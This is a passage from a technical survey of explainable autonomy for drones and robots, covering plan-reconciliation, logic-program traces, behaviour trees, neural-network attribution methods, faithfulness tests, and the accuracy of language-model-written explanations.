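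An explanation that leaves out details can stop making sense when the person learns more about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. One command, "tuck", does both. A person who expects the robot to drive off straight away needs only one correction, that driving requires a tucked arm. If the same person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it has no separate command to lower the torso. A longer explanation would include the fact that tucking also lowers the torso, so the plan would still make sense whatever the person learned next. Operators who work with the same machine every day would benefit most from longer explanations.

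People don't keep their explanations to a minimum unless asked to. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title, had students play a search-and-rescue robot and explain its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve students had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. Ten others were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations. Many students in the first group also left written notes, and they were less confident that map corrections were enough than that the corrections were necessary.

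The method's weak point is *H*, the person's model, which the original work assumed the machine already has. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes the method that way. The definition also assumes that people can find the best plan under their own model as reliably as a planner can. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes ways to loosen the first assumption, such as working with an incomplete model of the person or learning from users' feedback which explanations are sufficient. At a refinery, the software could use the last map on the operator's screen as a stand-in for *H*, although the operator may not have looked at it. The contrastive method avoids this problem because the operator's question reveals what the operator expected.

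### Rules that leave a trace

Many machines choose actions by following rules instead of comparing costs. A logic program consists of facts, such as "the drone has landed", and rules that derive one statement from others. The s(CASP) system runs such programs backwards. It starts with a query, finds a rule that would establish it, and tries to establish each of that rule's conditions in the same way until it reaches known facts. The steps that succeeded form a proof, which serves as the explanation.

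*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) uses templates to turn these proofs into English. A programmer writes a phrase for each kind of statement, with gaps for the names. The result can be stiff, and language models can write more fluently, but templates don't add reasons that aren't in the proof.

In *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, Varanasi, Meng and colleagues (2022) encoded the general safety rules of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a body for hobby pilots, and used s(CASP) to check a pilot's answers before a flight. In one sample output, an operator would read that the pilot has broken rule 7 because the aircraft weighs more than 55 pounds with fuel and has no certificate from the academy's programme for large models. The output also gives the smallest change that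 would fix this, which is to get the certificate. The rules took 86 milliseconds to run on average.

In these s(CASP) traces, "not blocked" normally means that the program cannot prove that the leg is blocked. The camera may have shown that the leg is clear, or there may be no images of it. The language has a separate form of "not" for definite evidence that something is false. A refinery system would need to use that form wherever an operator might mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that the way is clear.

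A behaviour tree is another common way to organise a robot's rules. It is a branching chart of checks and actions that the software runs through from the top, often many times a second. Each check or action returns success, failure or "still running". A "sequence" branch works through its items in order and stops at the first failure. A "fallback" branch tries its items in order until one succeeds or is still running. The refinery drone might have a fallback with three options: fly the direct leg if it is clear, fly the detour if the battery is above 30%, or return to base. One pass through the tree would leave this trace:

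- Direct leg clear: failure
- Battery above 30%: success
- Fly the detour: still running

The operator can see at once which check diverted the drone. The drone then took the detour because a designer had listed it as the second option. But the tree doesn't score the routes, so the trace doesn't show how much worse the direct leg would have been.

### A simulated drone that runs on s(CASP)

*Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, June 2026) uses such rules to fly a drone around a simulated city. Before each action, the software converts the state of the simulation into facts and queries s(CASP) for an action that would lead towards the goal. "Suggest" rules propose a useful action. "Legal" rules check that the action is physically possible and breaks no constraint, such as a ban on spraying a garden bed while a person is close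 to it. For example, take-off is both suggested and legal if the drone has landed.

The paper prints no sample justification, but these rules imply one for take-off:

- The software chose take-off because
  - a rule suggests take-off, since the drone has landed, and
  - take-off is legal, since the drone has landed.

The contents of such a proof depend on how the designer wrote the rules. At the refinery, if a rule suggests the detour whenever it leads to the next inspection point, the crane would not appear in the proof. If the rule suggests the detour only when the direct leg is not legal, s(CASP) must also prove that condition, so the boom appears in the explanation. When no rule suggests an action, the simulated drone's software picks any legal one by default. The proof then shows only that the action broke no rule, which doesn't answer the operator's question.

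The drone carried out five kinds of task: identifying an unknown object, checking a building for debris, finding vehicles in a no-driving zone, spraying garden beds and delivering an item. Each task took 23 to 39 seconds, and s(CASP) took 1.24 to 1.32 seconds on average to choose an action. Kimbrell and colleagues also tested navigation, the choice of the next action and the legality check separately, in ten scenarios each, and report no errors. They did not test whether the justifications helped people supervise the drone.

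They describe the decisions as "guaranteed to be correct and explainable". That guarantee is useful, but it covers only the step from facts and rules to an action, not the accuracy of the facts. The facts came directly from the simulator, so there were no camera or detector errors.

### A faithful trace of a mistake

A real drone gets its facts from perception. If the refinery drone's detector mistakes steam for a boom, the cost comparison and the s(CASP) proof are both faithful to the drone's reasoning but wrong about the site. Model reconciliation does the most harm here, because the smallest correction is "there is a boom across the direct leg". An operator who accepted it would come to believe in a boom that isn't there. However, Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to dispute a correction and change the machine's model instead, which at the refinery would mean deleting the boom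 from the map.

To do that, the operator has to know where the fact came from. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) describes an interface where users hover over an action to see the goals it serves, the beliefs it rests on and the sources of those beliefs. An operator of the refinery drone who saw "boom reported by the front camera, not confirmed by the laser scanner" would know what to check.

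Rules can be wrong as well. Kimbrell and colleagues illustrate a constraint by defining a location as unsafe if it is on fire and in a no-fly zone. A burning building outside a no-fly zone is therefore not unsafe under a literal reading of this definition. The hobby pilots' code requires a safety line between aircraft and spectators, but the program that Varanasi and colleagues print records a violation when the pilot uses one, apparently because a "not" is missing. In both cases the software would give a faithful explanation of a bad decision. One benefit of written rules is that anyone who reads the rule, or an explanation that quotes it, can spot the error. Reading the rules would not have exposed the Watchkeeper fault, however, because no single rule contained it.

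### Shortening a trace

Full proofs soon become too long to read during a flight. s(CASP) shortens them by including only what the query needs, not repeating proofs it has already given, and letting programmers hide chosen conditions. When either of two reasons would be enough, it gives only one. In an example from Arias and colleagues, a program for eye doctors rules out laser surgery for a patient who is short of money and for whom it already recommends corrective lenses. Either fact is enough to rule out surgery, but the proof includes only the lack of money.

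A trace that gives only one reason could mislead a drone operator. If a boom and strong gusts each rule out the direct leg, the trace may mention only the boom. An operator who sees that the boom is really steam could then delete it and order the drone back onto the direct leg, into the gusts. A safer system would check for a second reason before offering the operator an override.

A trace cut to its top line would have the same weakness as WK006's timeout caution. Model reconciliation suggests that it would be better to keep only the facts the operator doesn't already have. How much of this to show on the screen is a question of display design.

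### Answers within twenty seconds

The refinery operator has 20 seconds, and planning again can take much of that time or far longer. Krarup and colleagues timed 840 constrained problems from standard planning benchmarks. For each benchmark problem, the constraint added less than 4 seconds to the typical planning time, but the worst case added 117 seconds. These increases are on top of the original planning time, which was about four minutes for the slowest problem. In 86 cases the planner found no answer within its limit of three or six minutes.

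Reconciliation slows sharply as the differences between the two models increase, because the software may have to find the best plan again for every combination of corrections it tries. With three differences, the search by Chakraborti and colleagues took between 2 and 19 seconds. With ten, two of the four test problems took almost two hours. They also tried a faster, approximate test for whether a plan is the best one, but it does not guarantee that the explanation is complete.

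Rule systems can be just as slow without pruning. *VECSR* (Tudor, Arias and Gupta, 2025) describes an earlier household version of the s(CASP) software that started with nearly 3,000 lines of facts about a simulated flat. The simplest tasks took more than three minutes and the harder ones took days. The researchers cut this to near real time by loading only the facts about the relevant room and objects, and only the rules that the task could use. However, a fact that the software never loaded can't affect the decision or appear in the explanation. For example, a refinery drone that loaded only facts about its current area couldn't plan around a crane in the next one.

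The drone system's 1.3 seconds would be fast enough for the refinery, where the drone covers about 13 metres in that time, though Kimbrell and colleagues warn that it may be too slow for falling debris or fast vehicles. A planner can answer fastest when it has already computed the answer. If it stores the time and risk of the best route it rejected, and the total it calculated from them, the operator can compare the two routes as soon as the drone turns. Open-ended questions fit better before take-off. In the warehouse study, people with the full interface spent an average of 24 minutes on about five questions. A refinery operator could spend that time the day before a flight, asking what the drone would do if a crane blocked each leg in turn.

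## Explaining decisions made by neural networks

The planner that sent the refinery drone on a detour stored the boom and a score for each route, so software could look them up. A neural network controller that made the same turn would store neither, so engineers would have to work out the reason afterwards, by changing the network's inputs and watching its output or by tracing how numbers pass through it. They can also train the network from the start to provide more information about its decisions.

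### How a learned controller picks an action

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a small network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. The network takes six numbers as input: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. These pass through two layers of 128 units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive. The network then outputs three numbers, one for each action: turn 5 degrees left, keep straight on, or turn 5 degrees right.

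These outputs are Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow each action. The software takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The weights come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. Entering the no-fly zone cost the agent 200 points, touching the edge of the map cost 50, and each step away from the target cost 2. Reaching the target earned up to 200. After an action *a* in situation *s*, the training software adjusted the weights to bring *Q*(*s*, *a*) closer to

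*r* + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation)

where *r* is the reward just received and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The 200-point penalty therefore affected the weights, but it isn't stored in the finished network. A network of this size has about 17,800 adjustable numbers, and none of them stands for "avoid the zone". Networks that steer from camera images can have millions.

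Six kinds of method are meant to find the reasons for a neural network's decisions. Some explain a single decision, while others describe the network's whole policy, which is its mapping from situations to actions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | One decision, and a stand-in for missing inputs | A score for each input | How much did each input add to the output? |
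| Saliency map | One decision, often based on an image | A heatmap or bar chart | Which inputs is the output most sensitive to? |
| Counterfactual input | One decision and a different action | A changed input | What would have led to the other action? |
| Reward decomposition | A network trained on separate rewards | Predicted rewards of each kind | What does this action gain and give up? |
| Policy summary | Many recorded runs | A few short clips | What does the machine do when it matters most? |
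| Tree approximation | Many situations and the network's actions | A small decision tree | Which simple rules roughly match the network? |

### Shapley values

Shapley values are a form of feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a neural network, the players are the inputs and the payout is the change in the output.

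Suppose the refinery drone's network gives the detour a preference between 0 and 1, and the drone takes the detour if the preference is above 0.5. The preference is 0.1 with neither an obstacle reading nor a wind reading, 0.6 with the obstacle reading alone, 0.3 with the wind reading alone, and 0.9 with both. The obstacle reading adds 0.5 without the wind reading and 0.6 with it. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.55.

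In general, for *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of the other inputs, including the empty group. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the network's output when only that group is present. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs it is always ½, so

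φ(obstacle) = ½ (0.6 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.55

φ(wind) = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.25

The two values sum to 0.80, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that, once we choose how to treat missing inputs, these are the only additive scores that satisfy this condition and two others.

A neural network can't run with an input left out, so the software that explains its decisions has to replace that input with a stand-in value, called a baseline. The most widely used tool, SHAP, typically samples baselines from the whole dataset. *VARSHAP* (2025) points out that the resulting scores may not reflect how the model behaves on inputs close to the case being explained.

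The refinery calculation treated "no wind reading" as calm air. Suppose the software instead fills in a typical wind from past flights, and today's wind is typical. Replacing today's wind with the typical value then changes nothing, so the preference is 0.3 without the obstacle and 0.9 with it. Wind now scores 0 and the obstacle 0.6. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares today with a calm day and the second compares it with a usual day. An operator who saw "wind: 0" might wrongly conclude that wind doesn't affect the drone.

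*The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that SHAP can make worse errors, giving the most importance to inputs that don't affect the output and none to inputs that are critical. It attributes these errors to the usual choice of *v* rather than to Shapley's averaging, and proposes a different *v*. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives practical ways to compute the corrected scores. According to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), the scores also depend on how engineers encode an input, so recording wind as "light" or "strong" instead of in metres per second could change its importance.

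Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing, because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input. Twenty inputs make more than a million groups, so in practice engineers use approximations.

### Choosing a radio station in flight

Meer, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management*, applied Shapley values to a drone that communicates over the mobile phone network. A flying drone is in view of many ground stations and tends to switch between them too often. The researchers trained a neural network to choose the station from the drone's position, the amount of data waiting to be sent, and the strength and quality of nearby signals. The neural network made a median of 12 switches, compared with 75 for the conventional method.

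They approximated the Shapley values with DeepSHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the network instead of trying every group of inputs, for both simulated data and recordings from about 90 real flights. The amount of waiting data ranked first and position second in both. The signal measurements ranked in a different order in the real data, and for one station a weaker signal tended to raise the output.

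Engineers can use this ranking to look for possible problems. A network that relies heavily on position may have partly memorised one area's coverage, and might choose badly in another city. The mismatch between simulated and real signals also suggests that the simulator may be inaccurate. But Meer and colleagues report no test of whether the scores were faithful, such as removing the top-ranked inputs, and no operator used the scores to supervise a flight.

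### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which inputs the output is most sensitive to. It can be made by calculating gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. For the air-traffic agent, Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each of the six inputs at every step of a sample flight. The zone's coordinates had the most influence around steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passed the zone. After that, the target had the most influence until the flight ended at step 315. Mehmeti and colleagues interpreted this as a shift in the agent's priorities from safety to reaching the goal.

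The calculation does not fully support that reading. The gradient of the highest Q-value shows what would raise or lower the network's estimate of how good the situation is, not what would change its action. If moving the zone lowered all three Q-values equally, the map would show strong sensitivity, but the aircraft would still fly the same way. The gradient of the gap between the two highest Q-values would be closer to what a controller wants to know. The zone also stays in the middle of the map throughout the problem as Mehmeti and colleagues describe it. The network was therefore never trained with the zone elsewhere, and its sensitivity to such a move is an extrapolation. They call the method preliminary and did not try it with air traffic controllers.

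To explain a neural network's decision about an image, software can cover parts of the image and check how the output changes. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the black-box explainability of object detection models*, tested this approach on two industrial robot cells. They used 96 images of a workspace that a person shares with a robot arm, and seven of a table where an arm assembles battery kits.

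D-RISE explains the detection of a single object. It makes thousands of random masks, each hiding about three quarters of the image, and runs the detector on every masked copy. It then finds the detection in each copy that best matches the original, and scores the mask by how close the match is in position and confidence. Adding up the masks, weighted by their scores, produces a heatmap of the areas the detection depends on.

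The matching step was essential when several similar objects lay on the table. An older method, RISE, scores only whether the detector still finds something of the right class. When used to explain the detection of one battery among several, RISE put its hottest point on that battery in about 1% of cases, while D-RISE did so every time. In a sample image from the shared workspace, both methods highlighted the person's head. This is useful to an engineer because a detector that depends on heads might miss someone whose head is behind a machine.

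Andres and colleagues did not test their method with operators, and it would be slow for them to use. Most of the heatmaps required 5,000 masks, and the paper lists computing time as a limitation. A detector that processed 100 masked images a second would need 50 seconds to explain one object, but the refinery operator has only 20. Even if it arrived in time, a heatmap over the plume of steam would show the operator where to look but not why the detector classed steam as a boom.

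### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual input is a changed version of what the network received that would have led to a different action. It shows whether an input was decisive, which the Shapley values for the refinery drone don't show because both are positive. Without the wind reading, the preference for the detour is 0.6 and the drone still turns. Without the obstacle reading, it is 0.3 and the drone flies straight on. The operator could be told, "With no obstacle reported, the drone would have flown the direct leg," and would then know that the obstacle is the one thing worth checking on the camera.

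A counterfactual input changes the situation, unlike a planner's contrastive answer, which changes the route within the same situation. Such an input is easy to find when the network takes only two readings, but hard when it takes an image, because an image can be changed in countless ways. Some changes that flip the network's output are too slight for a person to see, so an operator would learn nothing from comparing the two images.

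Researchers train a second network to generate realistic counterfactual inputs, which show what would have led the first network to choose a different action, but this can fail. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) gives an example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player's character had moved right and the methods had to show what would have made it move left. One method produced a picture with no Ms. Pac-Man in it, while a later one drew the character in a safe place on the left of the maze. Counterfactual inputs are still rare in this field, and Saulières found only five works that generate them for a single action.

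### Keeping the rewards apart

In reward decomposition, engineers split the reward into kinds that people understand, such as time and collisions, before training the network to predict each kind separately. The controller adds up the predictions for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose the refinery drone's network predicts −40 for time and −50 for collisions on the direct leg, and −70 and −1 on the detour. The totals are −90 and −71, so the drone takes the detour. The operator can see that the detour loses 30 points on time but gains 49 on collisions. This is the same comparison as the planner's, but the figures are learned predictions instead of results from an explicit model. When there are many kinds of reward, the software can shorten the list to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

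The comparison is faithful to the choice because the action depends on the same totals. It doesn't explain why the network predicts −50 for collisions, which might be due to a boom or to steam. An engineer could compute Shapley values for that prediction alone to find out how much each reading contributed to it. A bigger drawback for companies is that they can't add reward decomposition to a controller they have already bought without retraining it.

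### Summaries and small trees

An operator who is about to supervise an unfamiliar drone may want to know how it usually behaves. Watching hundreds of hours of flights would be a poor way to find out, because little happens in most of them. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a situation by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values:

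importance = highest *Q* − lowest *Q*

In open sky, the refinery drone's Q-values might range only from −70 to −72, because a poor choice does little harm. Next to pipework, they might range from −60 to −200. HIGHLIGHTS would select the second situation and show what happened just before and after it. A variant avoids clips that are too similar.

The clips in the summary show real behaviour rather than an approximation, but they are chosen using the network's own estimates. If the network hasn't learned that a crane cable is dangerous, its Q-values for different actions near the cable will be close together, and the summary will leave that moment out. Engineers should also include clips of situations that people consider dangerous.

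A decision tree offers rules instead of examples. To make one, engineers record the network's action in many situations and train a small tree to copy it. The resulting rules might be: "If there is an obstacle within 50 metres, take the detour. Otherwise, take it if gusts exceed 12 metres per second." Trees are the most common readable substitute fitted to a policy, according to Saulières, who describes one with 1.1% as many parameters as the network it copied. LIME, another widely used method, fits a weighted sum instead of a tree, using only inputs similar to the one that led to a particular decision.

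A decision tree trained to copy a neural network may differ from it in the cases where errors do the most harm. A tree that matched the network in 98% of 10,000 recorded decisions would still differ in 200. If these were mostly rare cases, such as steam near a crane, the tree would explain the network's decisions incorrectly just when the operator needed the explanation. Engineers can avoid this problem by letting the tree fly the drone in place of the network. The tree's rules then determine what the drone does, and engineers can judge the tree by how well it flies.

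### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little connection to how the network made its decision. The usual check is a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their supposed importance, most important first, and records the network's confidence along the way. If the ranking is right, confidence drops sharply early on, so the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels ranked as important.

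A lower score is better, but the score means little without a comparison, and the fairest comparison is with deleting pixels at random. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) made this comparison on 198 images from a collection of semiconductor wafer defect patterns.

| Network | Pixels deleted in heatmap order | Pixels deleted at random |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 |
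| ResNet18 with attention | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 |

For DenseNet121, deleting pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them was slightly worse than deleting them at random, and for ResNet18 it was hardly better. Only ViT-Tiny's heatmap clearly identified pixels that the network relied on. It was made with attention rollout, a method that tracks how the network combines information from different patches of the image. Andres and colleagues also used deletion tests, in which D-RISE did better than RISE on both sets of images, but they report no comparison with random deletion.

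Deletion is also flawed, because an image with holes in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's confidence may fall simply because the image is strange. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network on the damaged images. They found that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists choices that can still affect the result, such as the size of the deleted patches and what replaces them.

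Another check is to scramble the network's weights, which erases what it learned. A map that explains what the network learned should then change a great deal. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed this test because their maps could still look sensible after the scrambling. Researchers still use the check, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a supplement to other tests because of its known shortcomings.

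Passing such tests would still not show that an explanation helps anyone. Saulières counted 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 55 included a user study and only 55 compared their explanations with another method's.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Some researchers conclude that post-hoc explanation is the wrong goal. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should use interpretable models from the start when a decision can do serious harm, because explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that a post-hoc explanation must be imperfect, because if it matched the network completely, people could use the explanation instead. It adds that imperfect explanations can create unwarranted trust in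 the network. Critics quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) go further and call post-hoc explanations mere rationalisations.

The argument also depends on interpretable models performing well enough. Rudin and colleagues point out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. They call these models the "Rashomon set". The set may include a model that people can understand, in which case choosing an opaque one has no advantage.

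*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that interpretable models cannot be used for every system. Some systems work from raw sensor data, and others are already in service or closed to inspection, so they can only be explained with a post-hoc method. The paper also cites an experiment on public policy problems in which interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. No operator could follow a decision tree with 5,000 branches, even though it is interpretable in principle.

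Rudin's logical point is sound for an explanation of the whole network, but an operator usually needs much less. The statement "Without the obstacle reading, the drone would have flown straight on" can be true of one decision without describing how the network behaves elsewhere, and engineers can test it by running the network again without that reading. The objection is stronger against heatmaps and decision trees that approximate the network, because their errors are harder to spot.

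For drones, the answer to this dispute depends largely on which part of the software is in question. Interpretable controllers are practical when the inputs are few and meaningful. Saulières cites directly trained decision trees that performed well compared with a neural network, and illustrates them with the task of balancing a pole on a cart. A camera delivers hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no short set of rules can identify a crane from them.

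Designers can divide the work between neural networks and readable rules. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) builds variables with a recognisable meaning into the middle of a robot's navigation policy, so that people can use them to follow its behaviour. Fuzzy rules, which allow a condition to be partly true, suit readings such as wind. Cantero and colleagues mention drones that use fuzzy rules to explain changes of route in bad conditions. At the refinery, one network could estimate the distance to an obstacle and the strength of the gusts, and readable rules could choose the route. The operator would see which estimate caused the turn. The network that mistook steam for a boom would remain opaque, so engineers would still need post-hoc methods to investigate it.

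### Inside robot foundation models

Some newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers have begun to study the internal workings of these networks with techniques developed for language models. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which describes itself as the first such study, found that fewer than a quarter of the neurons it examined had been repurposed for predicting actions, and that many of the rest represented concepts people could recognise.

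Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, asked whether a robot controlled by a neural network looks for the object it has to pick up or repeats a memorised movement. One model could put a can of soup in a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres, the model put the can on the floor.

Researchers recorded a network's internal activity during one task, then wrote that recording into the network while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The robot followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 trials with the model π0.5, and in 52% and 57% of trials with SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. If the recorded activity had represented the goal "pick up the cup", the robot would have reached for the cup in the new scene. On a real robot arm, the researchers also moved the original object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the gripper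 closed at the object's old position, on empty air or on whatever block was there.

Some repetition was to be expected because the recording replaced activity close to the network's output at every step. The experiment shows most clearly that this late activity holds positions in space, and that the robot didn't correct them using its camera. The failure with the basket suggests that this also happens in normal use.

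Reading out individual concepts is less reliable. Grant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features that people can try to label. For π0.5, one version averaged the activity over a planned movement and rebuilt it with an error of no more than 5%. When the robot ran on the rebuilt activity, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing part included the difference between approaching an object and grasping it.

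Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", or deleting the instruction strongly affected the predicted movements. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect. A robot that reaches for a cup after an operator asks for one may therefore be responding mainly to the scene. The explanation "reaching for the cup because you asked for it" would then be plausible but not faithful.

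The exact way to find which layers matter is to restore the original activity in one layer at a time, running the network again for each. A faster method uses gradients to estimate every layer's effect at once. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so engineers who use the faster method need to check it against the exact one for each new model.

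## Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a robot's data into a sentence that an operator can read in a second, such as "avoiding crane", but it can also write that sentence when nothing in the data supports it. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations*, point out that these models often lack information about a robot's internal state and tend to produce fluent but ungrounded text. How far the operator can rely on the sentence depends on what part, if any, the language model played in the decision.

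### Three ways to use a language model

In the simplest design, the language model explains a decision it had no part in making. A planner or a neural network sends the refinery drone on its detour, other software logs some of what happened, and the language model summarizes the log. The summary can be wrong because the software never logged the cause, or because the language model picked the wrong entry or added something that wasn't in the log.

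A language model can also do the planning. It receives a request and a list of the machine's skills, then writes a sequence of steps with reasons. At the refinery it might write "inspect tank 4 first, because a crane is working beside tank 3", and separate control software would fly the route. The crane may not have led the model to put tank 4 first, and the operator can't tell from the text whether it did. The control software may also depart from the plan. If it swerves around scaffolding on the way to tank 4, the language model's stated reason doesn't explain the swerve, because the model had no part in it.

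In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) distinguish models that plan, models that output motor commands, and models that do both. A vision-language-action model can do both by writing a few sentences about the scene and the next movement, then using those sentences as an extra input when it produces the movement. The text can therefore influence the movement, but the camera image and the instruction are also direct inputs, and the network may rely on those instead. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome.

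### Narrating a log

*A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024) connects a language model to a robot's behaviour tree. The software puts the tree, its current state and any broken assumptions into a prompt, and the language model answers the user's question.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, measured how often this kind of system finds the right cause. They simulated a robot that runs a memory exercise in which a person repeats a sequence of symbols. The robot's behaviour tree had 33 nodes, and the simulation had 26 variables. They ran the exercise with a typical simulated user, then changed one trait, for example by setting the user's memory to zero. They found the first point where the robot behaved differently and asked the system why. Because they had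 made the change, they knew a correct answer.

Two language models received a description of the task, the tree and a full record of the run. The smaller one, phi4, named the altered trait in 6% of runs when prompted for one reason and in 20% when prompted for several. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 named it in 45% and 53%, respectively. With the single-reason prompt, 188 of phi4's 190 usable answers mentioned a variable that didn't exist. Some of these names resembled real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the simulation.

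A conventional program did far better. It built a causal model of the tree and the simulated user, changed one value at a time, and recalculated the robot's behaviour. It found the altered trait in all 196 runs where the behaviour had changed, taking about half a second on average. The program had a correct model of the simulated user, but nobody has such a model of a real person or of a refinery in gusty wind. Both language models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and Love and colleagues accept that a better design than one large prompt might improve the results. Stronger models would probably score higher, but wrong answers read as well as right ones, so a company would have to repeat the test to find out.

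HEXAR, a later system for a household robot, restricts what each language model has to explain. As Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) describe in *HEXAR*, the robot has a task planner and four skills: moving between rooms, speaking, asking people for help and recommending pizzas. Each of these five modules has its own explainer:

- A fixed template reports that speech ran out of time.
- A causal model explains what happened when the robot asked for help.
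- LIME ranks the ingredients behind a pizza recommendation.
- One language model explains movement from navigation logs, after a filter has removed repetitive entries.
- Another explains plans from the user's request, the plan and the status of each step.

When a user asks a question, a selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a step failed. If so, it runs the explainer for the module where the problem occurred. Otherwise a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

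The researchers staged 20 situations on the real robot, including a blocked route and a person who refused to help. They recorded each with three versions of the task and asked three questions about every recording, which gave 180 explanations per method. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Found the cause | Contained a false statement | Found the cause with nothing false | Average time |
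|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All five explainers, merged by a language model | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |

Merging all five explainers usually kept the right cause but added errors. In one case, the robot couldn't drive because it was on its charger. HEXAR gave only that reason. The merged answer gave it too, but also claimed incorrectly that the plan was missing a trip to the kitchen for the coffee. A user who believed this might have rewritten a correct plan.

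These results come from situations the designers had prepared for. Each situation belonged to a module with its own explainer, and the navigation prompt listed the failures that could be identified from that module's logs. A fault that nobody had foreseen, like Watchkeeper's false landing, might not match any explainer. About one in 14 of HEXAR's explanations still contained a false statement that a reader couldn't have detected from the wording.

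### What people want to ask

HEXAR's test questions were all about causes, such as why the robot took so long. People who watch a robot at work want to know much more. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people a selection from 15 short videos and seven written reports of robots doing housework. The participants wrote down the questions they would want to ask and rated the importance of each one from 1 to 5. After the researchers removed commands, jokes and unclear entries, 1,893 questions remained, or about 19 per person. One researcher sorted them into 12 categories. A second sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them.

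| Category | Share of questions | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | – |
| What the robot is able to do | 12.6% | 3.64 |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | – |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| Possible problems and how it would handle them | 6.1% | 4.01 |

The importance figures account for some people giving higher ratings than others. "Why" questions made up less than a tenth of the total and had the second-lowest importance of the 12 categories. By contrast, nearly all the questions that Krarup and colleagues collected about plans began with "why". People reading a plan may wonder about its logic, while people watching a robot often want to know what it has just done.

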